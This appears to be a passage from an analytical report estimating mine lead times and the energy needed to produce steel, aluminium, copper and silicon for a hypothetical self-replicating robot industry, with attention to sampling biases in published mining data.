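A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that from 1990 onwards companies find the same number of deposits every year, and that each deposit takes between 5 and 25 years to open, with every length in that range equally likely. The true average is then 15 years. Grouped by the decade in which they open, the mines of the 1990s average 6.7 years, those of the 2000s 10.4 and those of the 2010s 14.4. Only the mines that open from 2020 to 2024 average the true 15 years. The average lead time appears to more than double, although the time it takes to open a mine has not changed.

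Lead times may still have risen. The 2025 edition mentions Russian mines found in the late 1980s, so the period it covers may start slightly earlier, which would raise the cap a little. But a comparison with the 1990s is not good evidence of a real rise, because a sample built this way would show one even if lead times had not changed.

The lead times of the 29 unopened projects are forecasts, based on start dates given by the owners or, where an owner gives none, estimated by S&P Global. In 2025 Manalo thought that Resolution, discovered in 1995, might open as early as 2030. By July 2026 its owners were giving a date in the mid-2030s, which added up to five years to its forecast lead time. Other changes lower the average, because projects that fail completely are removed from the list. S&P Global removed DPM Metals' Loma Larga gold project in Ecuador after the government revoked its licence.

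A deposit found in 1995 and still unopened in 2026 has a lead time of at least 31 years. Statisticians call such a figure censored, and they have methods that use the minimum without guessing the final value. A plain average must either leave the project out, which makes mining look faster than it is, or include a guess.

The average also depends on the mix of mines. Of the 127 in the 2023 edition, 70 were gold mines, which the loop has little use for, and none mined iron ore, bauxite or rare earths. Manalo also left out some satellite mines, new pits that use an existing mine's roads and mill, which are among the quickest ways to get more ore. For a copper mine on an untouched site, the same data's copper figure of 16.2 years is better than the general average, though the two are close.

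### What happened to the other discoveries

An average lead time also leaves out discoveries that never became mines. MinEx Consulting's *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017) includes them. It covers 4,676 significant discoveries since 1950, excluding bulk minerals such as iron ore and coal. Companies had turned 2,120 of them (45%) into mines, after an average of 12.4 years. Schodde, its author, warns that both figures are too low because many recent discoveries have not had time to become mines.

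He therefore groups discoveries by decade and plots what share of each group has opened after five years, ten years and so on. Comparing groups at the same age avoids the cap that distorts the S&P Global series. The later groups opened more slowly, and fewer of their deposits opened at all. He estimates that 50 to 70% of discoveries eventually become mines, depending on the metal, and that the average delay has grown to about 20 years.

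This is better evidence than the S&P Global series that mines now take longer to open, but it does not show why. Later discoveries may be deeper or lower-grade, in which case a self-replicating robot industry would face the same difficulty. Or owners may face more opposition and tighter finance, obstacles that a powerful state could partly remove.

Companies develop copper deposits less often than deposits of most other metals. According to Schodde's October 2025 figures, they develop fewer than 15% of copper deposits within 20 years of discovery, compared with 30% for gold. Most copper discoveries have not yet become mines, so S&P Global's 16-year lead time covers only the minority that have.

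The World Bank analysis, which Schodde co-wrote, fits a duration model to his data on 273 copper and 687 gold discoveries. Each factor in the model multiplies the expected time to production. With other factors held constant, copper takes about 1.7 times as long as gold. For copper discoveries in low-income countries since 2000, a rising copper price at the time of discovery cut two to three years from the wait, and government as good as Chile's or Namibia's might have cut up to two. *From commodity discovery to production*, a related working paper by Shaukat Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), reports the same finding on prices. The size of the deposit made no clear difference. The effects of price and government were each a sizeable part of the total wait, but not most of it.

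The World Bank also states that average lead times have fallen sharply in recent decades, the opposite of the S&P Global trend. The sample is probably the reason again. According to a footnote, the model includes only deposits that went into production, because data on the rest were not available. In the invented industry described earlier, mines discovered in the 2000s and open by 2015 have an average lead time of 8.3 years, because the slower ones have not opened yet. Average lead times can therefore appear to rise when mines are grouped by opening date and fall when they are grouped by discovery date, even if the industry has not changed.

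The reasons projects stall matter more to a self-replicating loop than the average lead time does. In *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (MinEx Consulting, 2025), Schodde finds that 52% of 250 copper and gold projects that had reached the study stage are stalled. Half of those, about 65 projects, are stalled because they would be unprofitable, and the other half over environmental, social or governance issues, mostly environmental and social. A group that wanted metal more than profit could take on some of the unprofitable projects, because ore that loses money at market prices still contains copper. Poor ore would require more rock, power and machines per tonne of metal, though, which would leave less power and fewer machines for the loop's own growth.

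### Thirteen, nineteen or twenty-nine years

S&P Global has published three different average lead times for mines in the United States. The 2023 edition gave 13 years, shorter than in Canada or Australia. Bonakdarpour and colleagues gave almost 29 years in 2024, the second longest in the world after Zambia. The April 2025 edition gave 19.1 years, compared with 15.5 worldwide.

The 13-year average came from three open mines, none on federal land. The 2024 study added ten American projects that had not opened and assumed that any without a planned date would start in 2030. For all 13 to average 29 years, the ten added projects must average about 34. The five that the study names average 33 years by its dates. They include the Pebble copper project in Alaska, found in 1990, and a Nevada lithium deposit found in 1978.

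The 2025 edition added only 20 unopened projects worldwide, compared with 141 in the 2024 study. A smaller share of slow American projects lowers the average. For example, six mines at 13 years each, plus Resolution at 35 and the Donlin gold project in Alaska at 37, would average just under 19 years. S&P Global does not give the actual mix, but a change in the mix could explain the drop from 29 to 19 years even if the speed of American mining did not change.

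The 29-year figure is quoted most often and needs the most caution. The National Mining Association, the industry's lobby, supported the study and agreed its scope, though S&P Global says the association supplied no data. The ten projects behind the figure had already proved slow. On the other hand, the study uses a 2030 start for projects that may never open, a generous assumption, as it notes. The study is good evidence that large American deposits can wait for decades, but it is close to useless as a forecast for a new mine with the government's full support.

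### The fastest mines

A mine's lead time depends heavily on the starting point used. Kamoa-Kakula produced its first concentrate on 25 May 2021, after what Ivanhoe Mines (2021) called 24 years of exploration and development. The table gives the time to first output from several starting points. For the two Zimbabwean lithium mines, the starting point is when a Chinese company took control.

| Mine | Clock starts | Years to first output |
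|---|---|---|
| Kamoa-Kakula | Exploration begins, 1997 | 24 |
| Kamoa-Kakula | Kamoa deposit found, 2008 | 13 |
| Kamoa-Kakula | Kakula deposit found, 2016 | 5 |
| Kamoa-Kakula | Work starts on the mill, May 2019 | 2 |
| Sabi Star | Buyer takes control, November 2021 | 1.5 |
| Arcadia | Buyer takes control, April 2022 | 1 |

The shortest lead time among the 127 mines in the 2023 S&P Global edition was six years from discovery. Kamoa-Kakula took less time than that if counted from the Kakula discovery, but the comparison is too favorable because Ivanhoe had been exploring the area for nearly two decades and the project was connected to the national grid by late 2016. The construction start date is also uncertain, since Ivanhoe reported breaking ground for the mill in May 2019, while the operator's timeline puts the start of mill construction in 2020.

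Several things made the two-year build possible. The ore was shallow, thick and nearly flat, and the owners planned to mine ore averaging 6.8% copper in the first five years, more than ten times an ordinary grade. At that grade, and with the same recovery as before, the illustrative case would need only 840,000 tonnes of ore a year instead of 11.4 million. The owners also overlapped steps that most companies do in order. They did the detailed engineering during the feasibility study and asked for bids on crushers, mills and flotation tanks before the study was finished. Tunnelling also sped up after the Chinese company CITIC Metal agreed in April 2019 to invest $459 million, and crews dug 647 metres in May, about 100 more than in April. The Congolese government owned a fifth of the project, which presumably helped with permits.

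Expanding an existing mine is faster than opening a new one. Kamoa Copper began building a second mill of similar size in 2021 and had it in commercial production in 2022. A self-replicating industry that already had one large, rich deposit could add capacity this way until it ran out of ore or power.

The mine's owners suspended operations in 2025 after seismic activity and flooding. Mining Weekly's *Zijin says copper target under pressure after Congo mine flood* (2026) reports that output was still recovering in August 2026. Zijin, a Chinese part-owner, expected its share of the year's output to fall by as much as 57,000 tonnes, more than the illustrative case uses in a year. The third expansion was meant to lift production to about 600,000 tonnes a year, but the 2026 forecast is 290,000 to 310,000. NetNewsLedger's *Ivanhoe Cuts 2027 Kamoa Kakula Copper Outlook* (2026) reports that Ivanhoe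 also cut its 2027 forecast in November. These reports don't attribute the problems to the fast construction, but a loop that took all its copper from this mine would have lost about half its supply for more than a year.

Arcadia, about 40 km from Harare, is the quickest of the Zimbabwean projects. The Chinese company Huayou bought the deposit for $422 million in April 2022 and spent another $300 million on a plant, which took nine months to build, according to Mining Weekly's *China's Huayou commissions $300m Zimbabwe lithium plant*. Exports began in April 2023. Huayou could move this fast because it had cash and the previous owner had already done the slow work of drilling and studying the deposit. Mining Weekly's *Arcadia lithium project, Zimbabwe* describes an optimised feasibility study that set out an open-pit mine and a plant for 2.4 million tonnes of ore a year.

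Chengxin, another Chinese company, took control of the Sabi Star deposit in November 2021, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Huayou Cobalt powers up lithium concentrate production in Zimbabwe*. ZimLive reports that the company commissioned a plant for 300,000 tonnes of concentrate a year in May 2023. Zimbabwe's ban on raw lithium ore exports in December 2022 sped up construction, because owners who wanted to sell abroad had to build plants in the country.

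Two other Chinese projects in Zimbabwe, sometimes counted as new mines, reused existing sites. Bikita has produced lithium since the 1950s, and its owner finished two expansions there in July 2026 (Haripersad, *Lithium mine projects enter trial production*, 2026). The first phase at Kamativi renovated an existing ore plant (Shanghai Metals Market, *Progress on Zimbabwe's Kamativi lithium project*, 2024). Reusing old sites like these saves time because much of the geological work, road building and permitting is already done.

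All the Zimbabwean plants also stop at concentrate. Someone still has to refine it, and that work has its own lead time.

### Fast-track permits

Many large mining countries have rewritten their permitting rules in the last three to four years, according to Manalo's 2026 edition, but it mentions no mine that has opened sooner as a result. Permit delays and withdrawn permits are still the main reason mines due to start from 2026 onwards are behind schedule, some by up to five years.

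Resolution has had as much political help as any American copper project. In April 2025, Manalo suggested that the executive orders issued that spring might let it start by 2030. In March 2026 its final environmental impact statement, the largest federal hurdle, was approved, and a court allowed the land exchange it needs. Yet the expected start has moved back, and Katie Jackson, who runs the copper business of the project's owner, Rio Tinto, said it could slip to the mid-2030s. Arizona still has to decide on permits for water, air and tailings, and lawsuits may follow.

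In August 2026 the US Export-Import Bank also issued a preliminary letter for up to $1.1 billion in loans to the Santa Cruz copper project in Arizona, according to Investing News Network's *Ivanhoe Q3 Copper Output Rises But Yearly Target Slips* (2026). The loans could cover most of the project's $1.24 billion cost. The developer aims to start producing copper in 2028.

It is too early to judge these reforms by mine output. A copper mine that got its last permit in the spring of 2025 and then took the average 2.4 years to build would open in the second half of 2027. Michigan's Eagle nickel and copper mine is a better test because it is older. The state permitted it in 2007, under a new law, just over a year after its feasibility study. Even with that quick approval, the mine didn't open until 2014, twelve years after the deposit was discovered.

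A quickly granted permit can also be revoked within months. Ecuador granted Loma Larga its environmental licence in June 2025 and revoked it in October, after protests by Indigenous groups, farmers and local officials who feared for the region's water. The owners now cannot start building.

A state that ran the loop itself would have an advantage over a company because it could issue its own permits and overrule objectors at home. It would still have to drill and test any unstudied deposit and then build the mine, and building a copper mine takes about two and a half years on average. On a well-studied deposit with rich ore near the surface, it might match the two years at Kakula. With ore a kilometre down, like Resolution's, it would take much longer.

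## Producing iron, aluminium, copper and silicon

Iron, aluminium and silicon are mined bound to oxygen, and most copper is mined bound to sulphur. The thermodynamic minimum for separating a metal from oxygen is the energy the metal would release by burning. Real plants use more because furnaces lose heat and electric current warms everything it flows through, and better control could save only part of the difference. Below, heat and fuel are given in gigajoules (GJ) and electricity in megawatt-hours (MWh), where 1 MWh is 3.6 GJ.

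Small plants cost more per tonne. Chemical engineers use a rule of thumb:

cost = constant × capacity^0.6

A plant a tenth the size of another costs about a quarter as much, so each tonne of yearly capacity costs two and a half times as much. This is mostly because a bigger vessel needs less wall and loses less heat for each tonne it holds. This scaling breaks down for equipment that comes in rows of identical units, such as electrolysis cells, because a small plant has fewer of them. There is no sharp minimum economic size, so a group in a hurry could build smaller plants, which would mainly require more steel and building work per tonne of capacity.

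### Iron and steel

Most new steel starts in a blast furnace, a tall shaft that takes iron ore, coke and limestone at the top and hot air at the bottom. Coke is what remains of coal after ovens bake out its tar and gas. It burns to carbon dioxide, which reacts with more coke to form carbon monoxide, and the carbon monoxide takes the oxygen from the ore:

C + O₂ → CO₂, then CO₂ + C → 2CO

Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

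Limestone turns to lime, which combines with the sand and clay in the ore to form slag. The slag floats on the liquid iron and drains off separately. The iron has absorbed 4 to 5% carbon, which would make it brittle, so an oxygen converter burns most of the carbon out. The burning gives off enough heat to melt more than a quarter of a tonne of cold scrap for each tonne of iron.

*Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues, 2000), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives 8.6 GJ per tonne as the minimum energy for making liquid steel from pure ore. The minimum for blast-furnace iron is 9.8 GJ, because the dissolved carbon is itself a fuel, and impurities in the ore and ash in the coke raise it to 10.4 GJ. Blast furnaces at the time used 13 to 14 GJ, at most about a third more than this minimum.

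A whole steelworks uses much more energy. The *Sustainability Indicators report 2025* (2025) from worldsteel, the industry's trade association, gives 23.9 GJ per tonne of steel for the blast furnace and converter in 2024, including steps such as making coke. The average for all steel fell from about 50 GJ per tonne in the 1960s to 20.1 GJ in 2007, but it was 21 GJ in 2024, despite seventeen more years of effort by a large industry with high fuel bills.

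A blast furnace typically needs about 1.5 tonnes of ore and 500 kg of coke and coal per tonne of iron. Ordinary coal cannot replace all the coke, because the lumps of coke also hold up the ore above them and leave gaps for the gas. A steelworks therefore needs coke ovens, and usually a plant that bakes fine ore into lumps. Companies rarely build a new furnace for less than a million or two tonnes a year. Small furnaces making 100,000 to 300,000 tonnes a year run in India, Brazil and China, but they use more fuel per tonne.

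Direct reduction avoids the coke. Pellets of ore move down a shaft at 800 to 1,000°C, below their melting point, while a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen made from natural gas strips out the oxygen. Hydrogen does its part of the work through this reaction:

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

Direct reduction produces solid, porous iron, which an electric arc furnace then melts. Fruehan and colleagues put the minimum energy for the reduction at 8.4 GJ per tonne. Because nothing melts in the shaft furnace, the impurities stay in the iron and the electric furnace must melt them too. The method therefore needs richer ore, usually pellets with about 67% iron. The electric furnace also uses up a kilogram or two of graphite electrode per tonne of steel, as well as lime.

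By worldsteel's count, direct reduction used 23.3 GJ per tonne in 2024, hardly less than the blast furnace. The comparison is misleading for a loop with its own solar panels, because worldsteel must be counting the fuel that power stations burn, around 10 GJ for each MWh. Its *Energy use in the steel industry* (May 2026) puts electricity at 50 to 70% of the energy for melting scrap, which would be 5 to 7 GJ per tonne, but Fruehan and colleagues found that electric furnaces use only 2.1 to 2.4 GJ in all. At 10 GJ per MWh, the figure for direct reduction corresponds to 0.6 to 0.9 MWh of electricity and 14 to 17 GJ of fuel per tonne, with a charge that is 30% scrap.

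For a small plant built quickly, direct reduction is the better choice. It needs no coke ovens, and the assumed 500,000 tonnes of steel a year would suit a single shaft furnace of a size that companies built in the 1970s. Gas-fired shafts today often make two million tonnes or more a year. India also has hundreds of coal-fired rotary kilns, some making only 30,000 tonnes a year, though they use more fuel and produce dirtier iron. The main drawback of gas-fired direct reduction is that the plant depends on a gas pipeline.

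Hydrogen made from water would remove that tie. The reaction above needs 54 kg of hydrogen per tonne of iron, and electrolysers use about 52 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram, so making the hydrogen takes 2.8 MWh. Heating the hydrogen, melting the iron and rolling the steel bring the total to about 4 MWh per tonne. The steelworks then needs more than four times the electricity of the gas route, plus a large electrolyser plant. worldsteel describes new plants designed to switch from gas to hydrogen later, and a loop could also start with gas and switch later.

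Electrolytic ironmaking would apply electric current directly to the ore, using at least about 2.1 MWh per tonne of iron. Boston Metal, in Massachusetts, passes current through molten oxide at about 1,600°C and taps liquid iron. In early 2025 it reported making more than a tonne in its first industrial-sized cell. Electra, in Colorado, dissolves ore in acid and plates out iron at about 60°C, and the European project Siderwin plated iron from grains of ore suspended in caustic soda. In its May 2026 overview, worldsteel still lists electric steelmaking among the industry's pilot projects and says breakthrough technologies have yet to reach commercial scale.

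The low-temperature cells would suit a small plant because output depends on the number of cells. They would also tolerate interruptions better than a furnace. But a group that chose them in 2026 would have to develop the process as well as build the plant, and no one has shown how long the cells last at full scale.

### Aluminium

Aluminium needs two plants, a refinery that extracts pure aluminium oxide (alumina) from bauxite and a smelter that splits the alumina. The refinery uses the Bayer process. It cooks crushed bauxite in hot caustic soda under pressure, at 140 to 270°C depending on the ore, and the aluminium dissolves:

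Al(OH)₃ + NaOH → NaAl(OH)₄

Iron oxide stays solid, and settling tanks and filters remove it as red mud. The liquor then cools, and seed crystals make the reaction run backwards over a day or two, so that aluminium hydroxide grows on them. A kiln at about 1,000°C drives off the water:

2Al(OH)₃ → Al₂O₃ + 3H₂O

The kiln reaction needs at least 1.8 GJ per tonne of alumina, but refineries use around 10 GJ, mostly to heat the liquor each time it goes round the circuit. Each tonne of alumina also takes two to three tonnes of bauxite and 50 to 100 kg of caustic soda.

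Alumina melts above 2,000°C, so smelters dissolve it in a bath of molten cryolite, a fluoride of sodium and aluminium, at about 960°C. In the Hall-Héroult process, current flows from carbon blocks (the anodes) through the bath to a pool of liquid aluminium at the bottom of the cell. The oxygen burns the anodes away:

2Al₂O₃ + 3C → 4Al + 3CO₂

Burning carbon supplies part of the energy, which cuts the minimum from 8.6 to 5.6 MWh per tonne of aluminium. The electricity a cell uses in practice follows from its voltage, because each kilogram of aluminium needs a fixed amount of electric charge:

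kWh per kg = 2.98 × voltage ÷ current efficiency

A good aluminium cell runs at 4.2 volts and uses 94% of its current to make metal, so it consumes 13.3 MWh of electricity per tonne. The chemical reaction needs less than two volts. The rest pushes current through the bath, the carbon and the connections, and much of that energy becomes the heat that keeps the bath liquid. A smelter could therefore approach the theoretical minimum energy use only with a very different cell.

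The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* reports both this direct-current figure and a higher one that includes rectifier losses and power for pollution control but excludes casting and anode making. The higher figure is typically about 14 MWh per tonne. World totals provide a rough check. Smelters use at most 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, according to AlCircle's *The geography of green aluminium*, and produced 36.5 million tonnes in the first half of 2025, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H1 2025*. At that pace, they used at most about 13 MWh per tonne. Adding 20 GJ for the alumina to 14 MWh (about 50 GJ) also gives roughly the World Economic Forum's total of around 70 GJ per tonne of new aluminium.

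Making a tonne of aluminium uses about 420 kg of anode, against a theoretical minimum of 334 kg, and workers replace each anode block after about four weeks. The cells also need 15 to 20 kg of aluminium fluoride per tonne to replace losses from the bath. If too little alumina dissolves in the bath, an anode effect occurs: the cell's voltage jumps and it can emit perfluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Steady feeding prevents most anode effects, and machines could well control it better than human crews.

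The anodes make closure harder because they consist of petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, bound with pitch from coke ovens. Making the assumed 80,000 tonnes of aluminium a year would take about 34,000 tonnes of anodes, and a loop without an oil refinery would have to buy the coke or make a substitute. Several companies are testing anodes that don't burn, which would solve this but raise the minimum energy back to 8.6 MWh per tonne of aluminium.

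A modern aluminium smelter has a line of 250 to 400 cells in series and makes 300,000 tonnes or more a year. Each cell runs at 400,000 amperes or above and makes about 1,100 tonnes a year. The illustrative case would need only 73 such cells, whose combined 300 volts are awkwardly low for the rectifiers. An older 150,000-ampere design would need about 190 cells at 800 volts, which was normal for a smelter in the 1970s. A small smelter is therefore feasible, though it would use perhaps 10 to 15% more power. Its main weakness is that the cells must run continuously, because the bath freezes after a few hours without current and restarting a line can take months.

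The alumina refinery is harder to shrink. Its tanks, heat exchangers and filters follow the cost rule, so new refineries usually make at least a million tonnes a year, while the illustrative case needs 154,000 tonnes. The quickest plan for a small group would be to build the smelter first and buy alumina, which is shipped worldwide as a dry powder.

### Copper

Sulphide ores hold most of the world's copper, and the usual mineral is chalcopyrite, CuFeS₂. After grinding, the mill adds a few tens of grams of a chemical called a xanthate per tonne of ore, which makes the copper-bearing grains repel water and stick to air bubbles. The concentrate is about 30% copper whatever the ore's grade. A smelter blows it into a furnace with oxygen and sand:

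2CuFeS₂ + O₂ → Cu₂S + 2FeS + SO₂

2FeS + 3O₂ → 2FeO + 2SO₂

The iron oxide joins the sand as slag. A second furnace blows air through the remaining copper sulphide:

Cu₂S + O₂ → 2Cu + SO₂

The reactions in copper smelting release about 10 GJ per tonne of copper, so the thermodynamic minimum energy for smelting is below zero. Smelters still use 9 to 13 GJ per tonne to make oxygen, clean the gas and keep the furnaces hot, according to studies collected in *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016). Electrorefining, which moves copper from an impure slab to a pure sheet, takes almost no energy in theory but 3 to 6 GJ per tonne in practice.

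Most of the energy used to produce copper therefore goes into handling rock. One of those studies used data from eight mines of the American company Freeport-McMoRan. The table gives the study's results in GJ per tonne of copper, using the middle of its range for grinding.

| Step | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing and grinding | 9.4 | 18.3 | 36.7 |
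| Flotation and tailings | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Electrorefining | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Total | 34.9 | 53.3 | 89.4 |

Halving the ore grade doubles the ore needed per tonne of copper, so mining, crushing, grinding and flotation must each handle twice as much. Smelting and refining are unaffected because the amount and grade of concentrate stay the same.

Koppelaar and Koppelaar also fitted a curve to 191 values from 28 mining operations, in which energy use rises much faster as the ore grade falls. For an open pit 300 metres deep, it gives 52 GJ per tonne of copper in concentrate at 0.5% ore, 95 GJ at 0.4% and 255 GJ at 0.3%. They describe grades below 0.5% as a possible biophysical barrier at current efficiency. But going from 0.5% to 0.3% takes only two-thirds more ore, which on its own would raise 52 GJ to 87. Poorer ores may also need finer grinding and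 yield a smaller share of their copper, which would explain some of the remaining increase. More of it probably comes from their choice of equation, which makes energy use grow exponentially with the tonnes of ore per tonne of metal. For open pits, the equation accounts for 63% of the variation between the mines, which is too little to trust it at the lowest grades.

The average grade of copper ore fell from about 2% to 0.8% over the twentieth century, yet the American price of copper, after inflation, also fell. Arndt and Philibert (2025) argue that better technology has let copper miners work poorer deposits without major increases in energy use. In Chile, however, the copper industry's energy use rose 53.9% between 2010 and 2024 while output rose 1.6%, according to *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025), the yearly energy survey by Cochilco, the state copper commission.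 Energy use per tonne rose from about 24 to 36 GJ. Cochilco attributes the rise to lower grades, deeper pits, harder rock, more waste, and the pumping and desalination of seawater, which now takes 6% of the industry's energy. Technology can offset falling grades for a long time, but the Chilean data are a good reason not to count on it.

Oxide ores allow a different route. Workers pile crushed ore on a plastic liner and trickle dilute sulphuric acid through it for months:

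CuO + H₂SO₄ → CuSO₄ + H₂O

An organic liquid then picks up the copper and leaves most of the iron behind, and strong acid washes the copper out again. Electrowinning passes a current through this solution, so that pure copper settles on metal sheets and oxygen bubbles off at lead anodes:

2CuSO₄ + 2H₂O → 2Cu + O₂ + 2H₂SO₄

Electrowinning copper takes about 2.4 MWh per tonne, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.75 MWh, because cells run at around 2 volts instead of 0.9. With 0.5% ore, the whole route takes about 31 GJ per tonne by the Freeport-McMoRan figures, compared with 53 GJ for the sulphide route. Another estimate in the same review is 45 GJ for leaching and electrowinning alone with 1% ore, so it is uncertain whether this route uses less energy.

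Leaching has a clearer advantage in size, because its plants can be much smaller than smelters. A flash smelter, the usual modern kind, typically makes 200,000 tonnes of copper a year or more, along with about three tonnes of sulphuric acid per tonne of copper that has to be sold. Limits on sulphur dioxide that took effect in 2018 forced Chilean smelters to cut the number of furnaces and invest heavily, and two closed around that time. A leaching plant consists of heaps, ponds and rows of cells, and it can work at 10,000 tonnes a year. The assumed 50,000 tonnes would be an ordinary size for a leaching plant.

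Leaching works only on certain ores. Chalcopyrite dissolves very slowly in dilute acid, and the oxides lie mostly near the surface, so miners reach them first. Chile's output of leached copper fell 41% from 2010 to 2024, while its concentrate output rose 29%. Leaching also recovers less of the copper, often 60 to 80%. A self-replicating industry with a choice of deposits should look for a shallow oxide one. If it can't find one, it should sell its concentrate to a smelter and buy back metal until it has grown enough to justify its own smelter. An ore as rich as Kamoa-Kakula's, at 6.8% copper, would reduce energy use more than any choice of process, since mining and milling would take only a few GJ per tonne of copper.

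### Silicon

Silicon begins as lumps of quartz. An electric arc furnace heats them with coal, coke or wood chips to about 2,000°C, and the carbon takes the oxygen:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

The theoretical minimum energy for making metallurgical silicon is 6.8 MWh per tonne, and furnaces use 11 to 13. Each tonne also takes about 2.7 tonnes of quartz, more than a tonne of carbon and roughly 100 kg of electrode. The silicon is 98 to 99% pure, which is enough for aluminium alloys. A furnace making 10,000 tonnes a year draws about 14 megawatts, a common size, so scale is not an obstacle at this step.

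Solar cells need silicon of at least 99.9999% purity, which the industry calls 6N for its six nines, and makers of efficient modern cells ask for about 9N. Chips need 9N to 11N, or at most one foreign atom in a hundred billion at the top of that range. To get there, a plant turns the silicon into trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32°C and that operators can distil again and again:

Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

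In the Siemens process, the purified vapour then passes over thin silicon rods glowing at about 1,100°C, and silicon settles on them:

SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

Purifying silicon starts and ends with the same element, so the theoretical minimum energy is almost zero. It is still the most energy-intensive step in the list, because the silicon rods radiate heat for days towards cooled steel walls. The Chinese company Tongwei used 46 kWh per kilogram in 2024, according to OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*. The industry average that year was 6.69 kilograms of coal equivalent per kilogram, according to SMM. The average producer would therefore fail the new Chinese limit of 6.3. Under China's conversion factor, 6.69 kilograms of coal equivalent is 54 kWh, of which about 90%, or 49 kWh, is electricity.

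A newer method grows silicon grains in a fluidised bed, where gas keeps the grains floating, and needs much less heat. GCL Technology, its main producer, claims to use 13.8 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon. InfoLink's *Polysilicon energy standard issued* (2026) puts the total energy use of such producers at 3.7 to 4.2 kilograms of coal equivalent per kilogram, or 30 to 34 kWh. On that basis, the saving over the Siemens process is closer to 40% than to 70%.

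Solar and chip factories then melt the silicon in a quartz crucible, dip in a small seed crystal, and slowly pull it upwards while turning it, so that silicon freezes onto it as a single crystal. Heating and melting the silicon takes at least 0.85 kWh per kilogram, but China's draft limits for this process correspond to 18 to 22 kWh per kilogram, because each batch keeps the melt hot for many hours in a stream of argon.

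A new polysilicon plant now usually makes 50,000 tonnes or more a year, though plants of a few thousand tonnes supplied the whole industry until about 2005. The assumed 10,000 tonnes would need perhaps 150 to 200 pulling machines, which a factory can add one at a time. A small, hurried group would want to avoid the purification, since trichlorosilane burns in air and a trace of boron or phosphorus spoils a batch. For solar cells, it could instead clean metallurgical silicon without chlorine, using slags, acid and slow freezing, which pushes impurities to one end of the block. Several firms sold such silicon around 2010. Making it took perhaps half the energy, but the cells were slightly less efficient, and cheap polysilicon drove it off the market. Chips cannot use it, but they need so little silicon that theirs could be bought from outside the loop.

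### Quartz for the crucibles

Crystal pulling needs much purer quartz than the lumps used in the arc furnace. The quartz crucible slowly dissolves into the melt, so its inner layer must be at least 99.998% silica, with almost no sodium, potassium or lithium and few bubbles. Most of the natural quartz that meets this standard comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine it.

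Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, which mine high-purity quartz at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, stopped work on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. The floods cut the town's power, roads and railway. Sibelco was producing and shipping again about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp restarted within weeks. The stoppage caused no lasting shortage because crucible makers had stocks and solar companies were already making more wafers than they could sell. It would have been more serious if the processing plants had flooded badly, since no other mine could have replaced their output that year.

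Supply has broadened somewhat since then. Sibelco had already begun a $200 million expansion meant to double its capacity. In April 2025 China's natural resources ministry announced deposits in Henan and Xinjiang that had yielded samples of 99.995% silica or better. The samples are promising, but a mine still has to deliver the same purity, with few bubbles, in every batch.

This risk is manageable for the loop because it needs little quartz. If a 100 kg crucible lasts for three tonnes of crystal, the assumed 10,000 tonnes a year would use about 330 tonnes of quartz, only part of it of the highest grade. A group could store five years' supply in one warehouse, though a loop that doubled every year would use it up in well under three. The group could also make synthetic silica, since the purification plant produces silicon tetrachloride as a by-product, and burning that with hydrogen and oxygen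 gives very pure silica. Chip companies already line crucibles with synthetic silica. It costs more than natural quartz, mainly because it takes more energy to make, but at 33 kg per tonne of crystal that energy would be a very small part of the total.

### Yearly energy for the illustrative case

The table below multiplies the assumed tonnages by an energy figure for each material. Steel is assumed to be made by the gas route, using 0.9 MWh and 16 GJ per tonne, because worldsteel's ranges are for a charge with 30% scrap and the loop starts from ore. Aluminium takes 14.5 MWh per tonne, including the refinery and casting, and 34 GJ, of which the anodes account for 14 GJ. Copper comes from 0.5% sulphide ore. Its mining energy is counted as diesel and its milling energy as electricity, roughly as Cochilco finds in Chile, and its smelting and refining energy is split evenly between fuel and electricity.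 Silicon takes 13 MWh per tonne in the arc furnace, including losses, 49 MWh for purification and 20 MWh for crystal pulling, plus 56 GJ of carbon and steam. Fuel includes the gas and carbon that remove oxygen from the ore, counted at the heat they would give if burnt.

| Material | Tonnes a year | Electricity, MWh per tonne | Electricity, TWh a year | Average electric power, MW | Heat and fuel, GJ per tonne | Heat and fuel, PJ a year | Average heat, MW |
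|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 500,000 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 51 | 16 | 8.0 | 254 |
| Aluminium | 80,000 | 14.5 | 1.16 | 132 | 34 | 2.7 | 86 |
| Copper | 50,000 | 8.6 | 0.43 | 49 | 22 | 1.1 | 35 |
| Silicon | 10,000 | 82 | 0.82 | 94 | 56 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Total | 640,000 | | 2.86 | 326 | | 12.4 | 393 |

One petajoule (PJ) is a million GJ. The total demand is a steady 326 MW of electricity, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and slightly more than 326 MW of heat. Silicon uses 29% of the electricity despite being under 2% of the mass. Two-thirds of the fuel goes to steel, which is 78% of the mass.

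Per robot, this comes to 2,860 kWh of electricity. The five kilowatts of panels assumed for each robot deliver about 8,760 kWh a year, so they generate the electricity needed for the next robot's materials, including its panels, in about four months. If production runs on this much solar power, the doubling time cannot be shorter than that. The limit could shift with more panels per robot, which would increase both the electricity output and the silicon required. The estimate excludes the robots' own consumption and the power for machining, assembly and magnets.

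The power margin is smaller than the four-month figure suggests. Each robot's panels supply about 500 watts beyond the 500 it uses, and making metals and silicon takes 326 of those. Switching the steelworks from gas to hydrogen would add about 1.55 TWh a year, or 177 MW, bringing the total to about 500 watts per robot and using all the remaining power. A loop that runs without natural gas therefore needs considerably more than five kilowatts of panels per robot.

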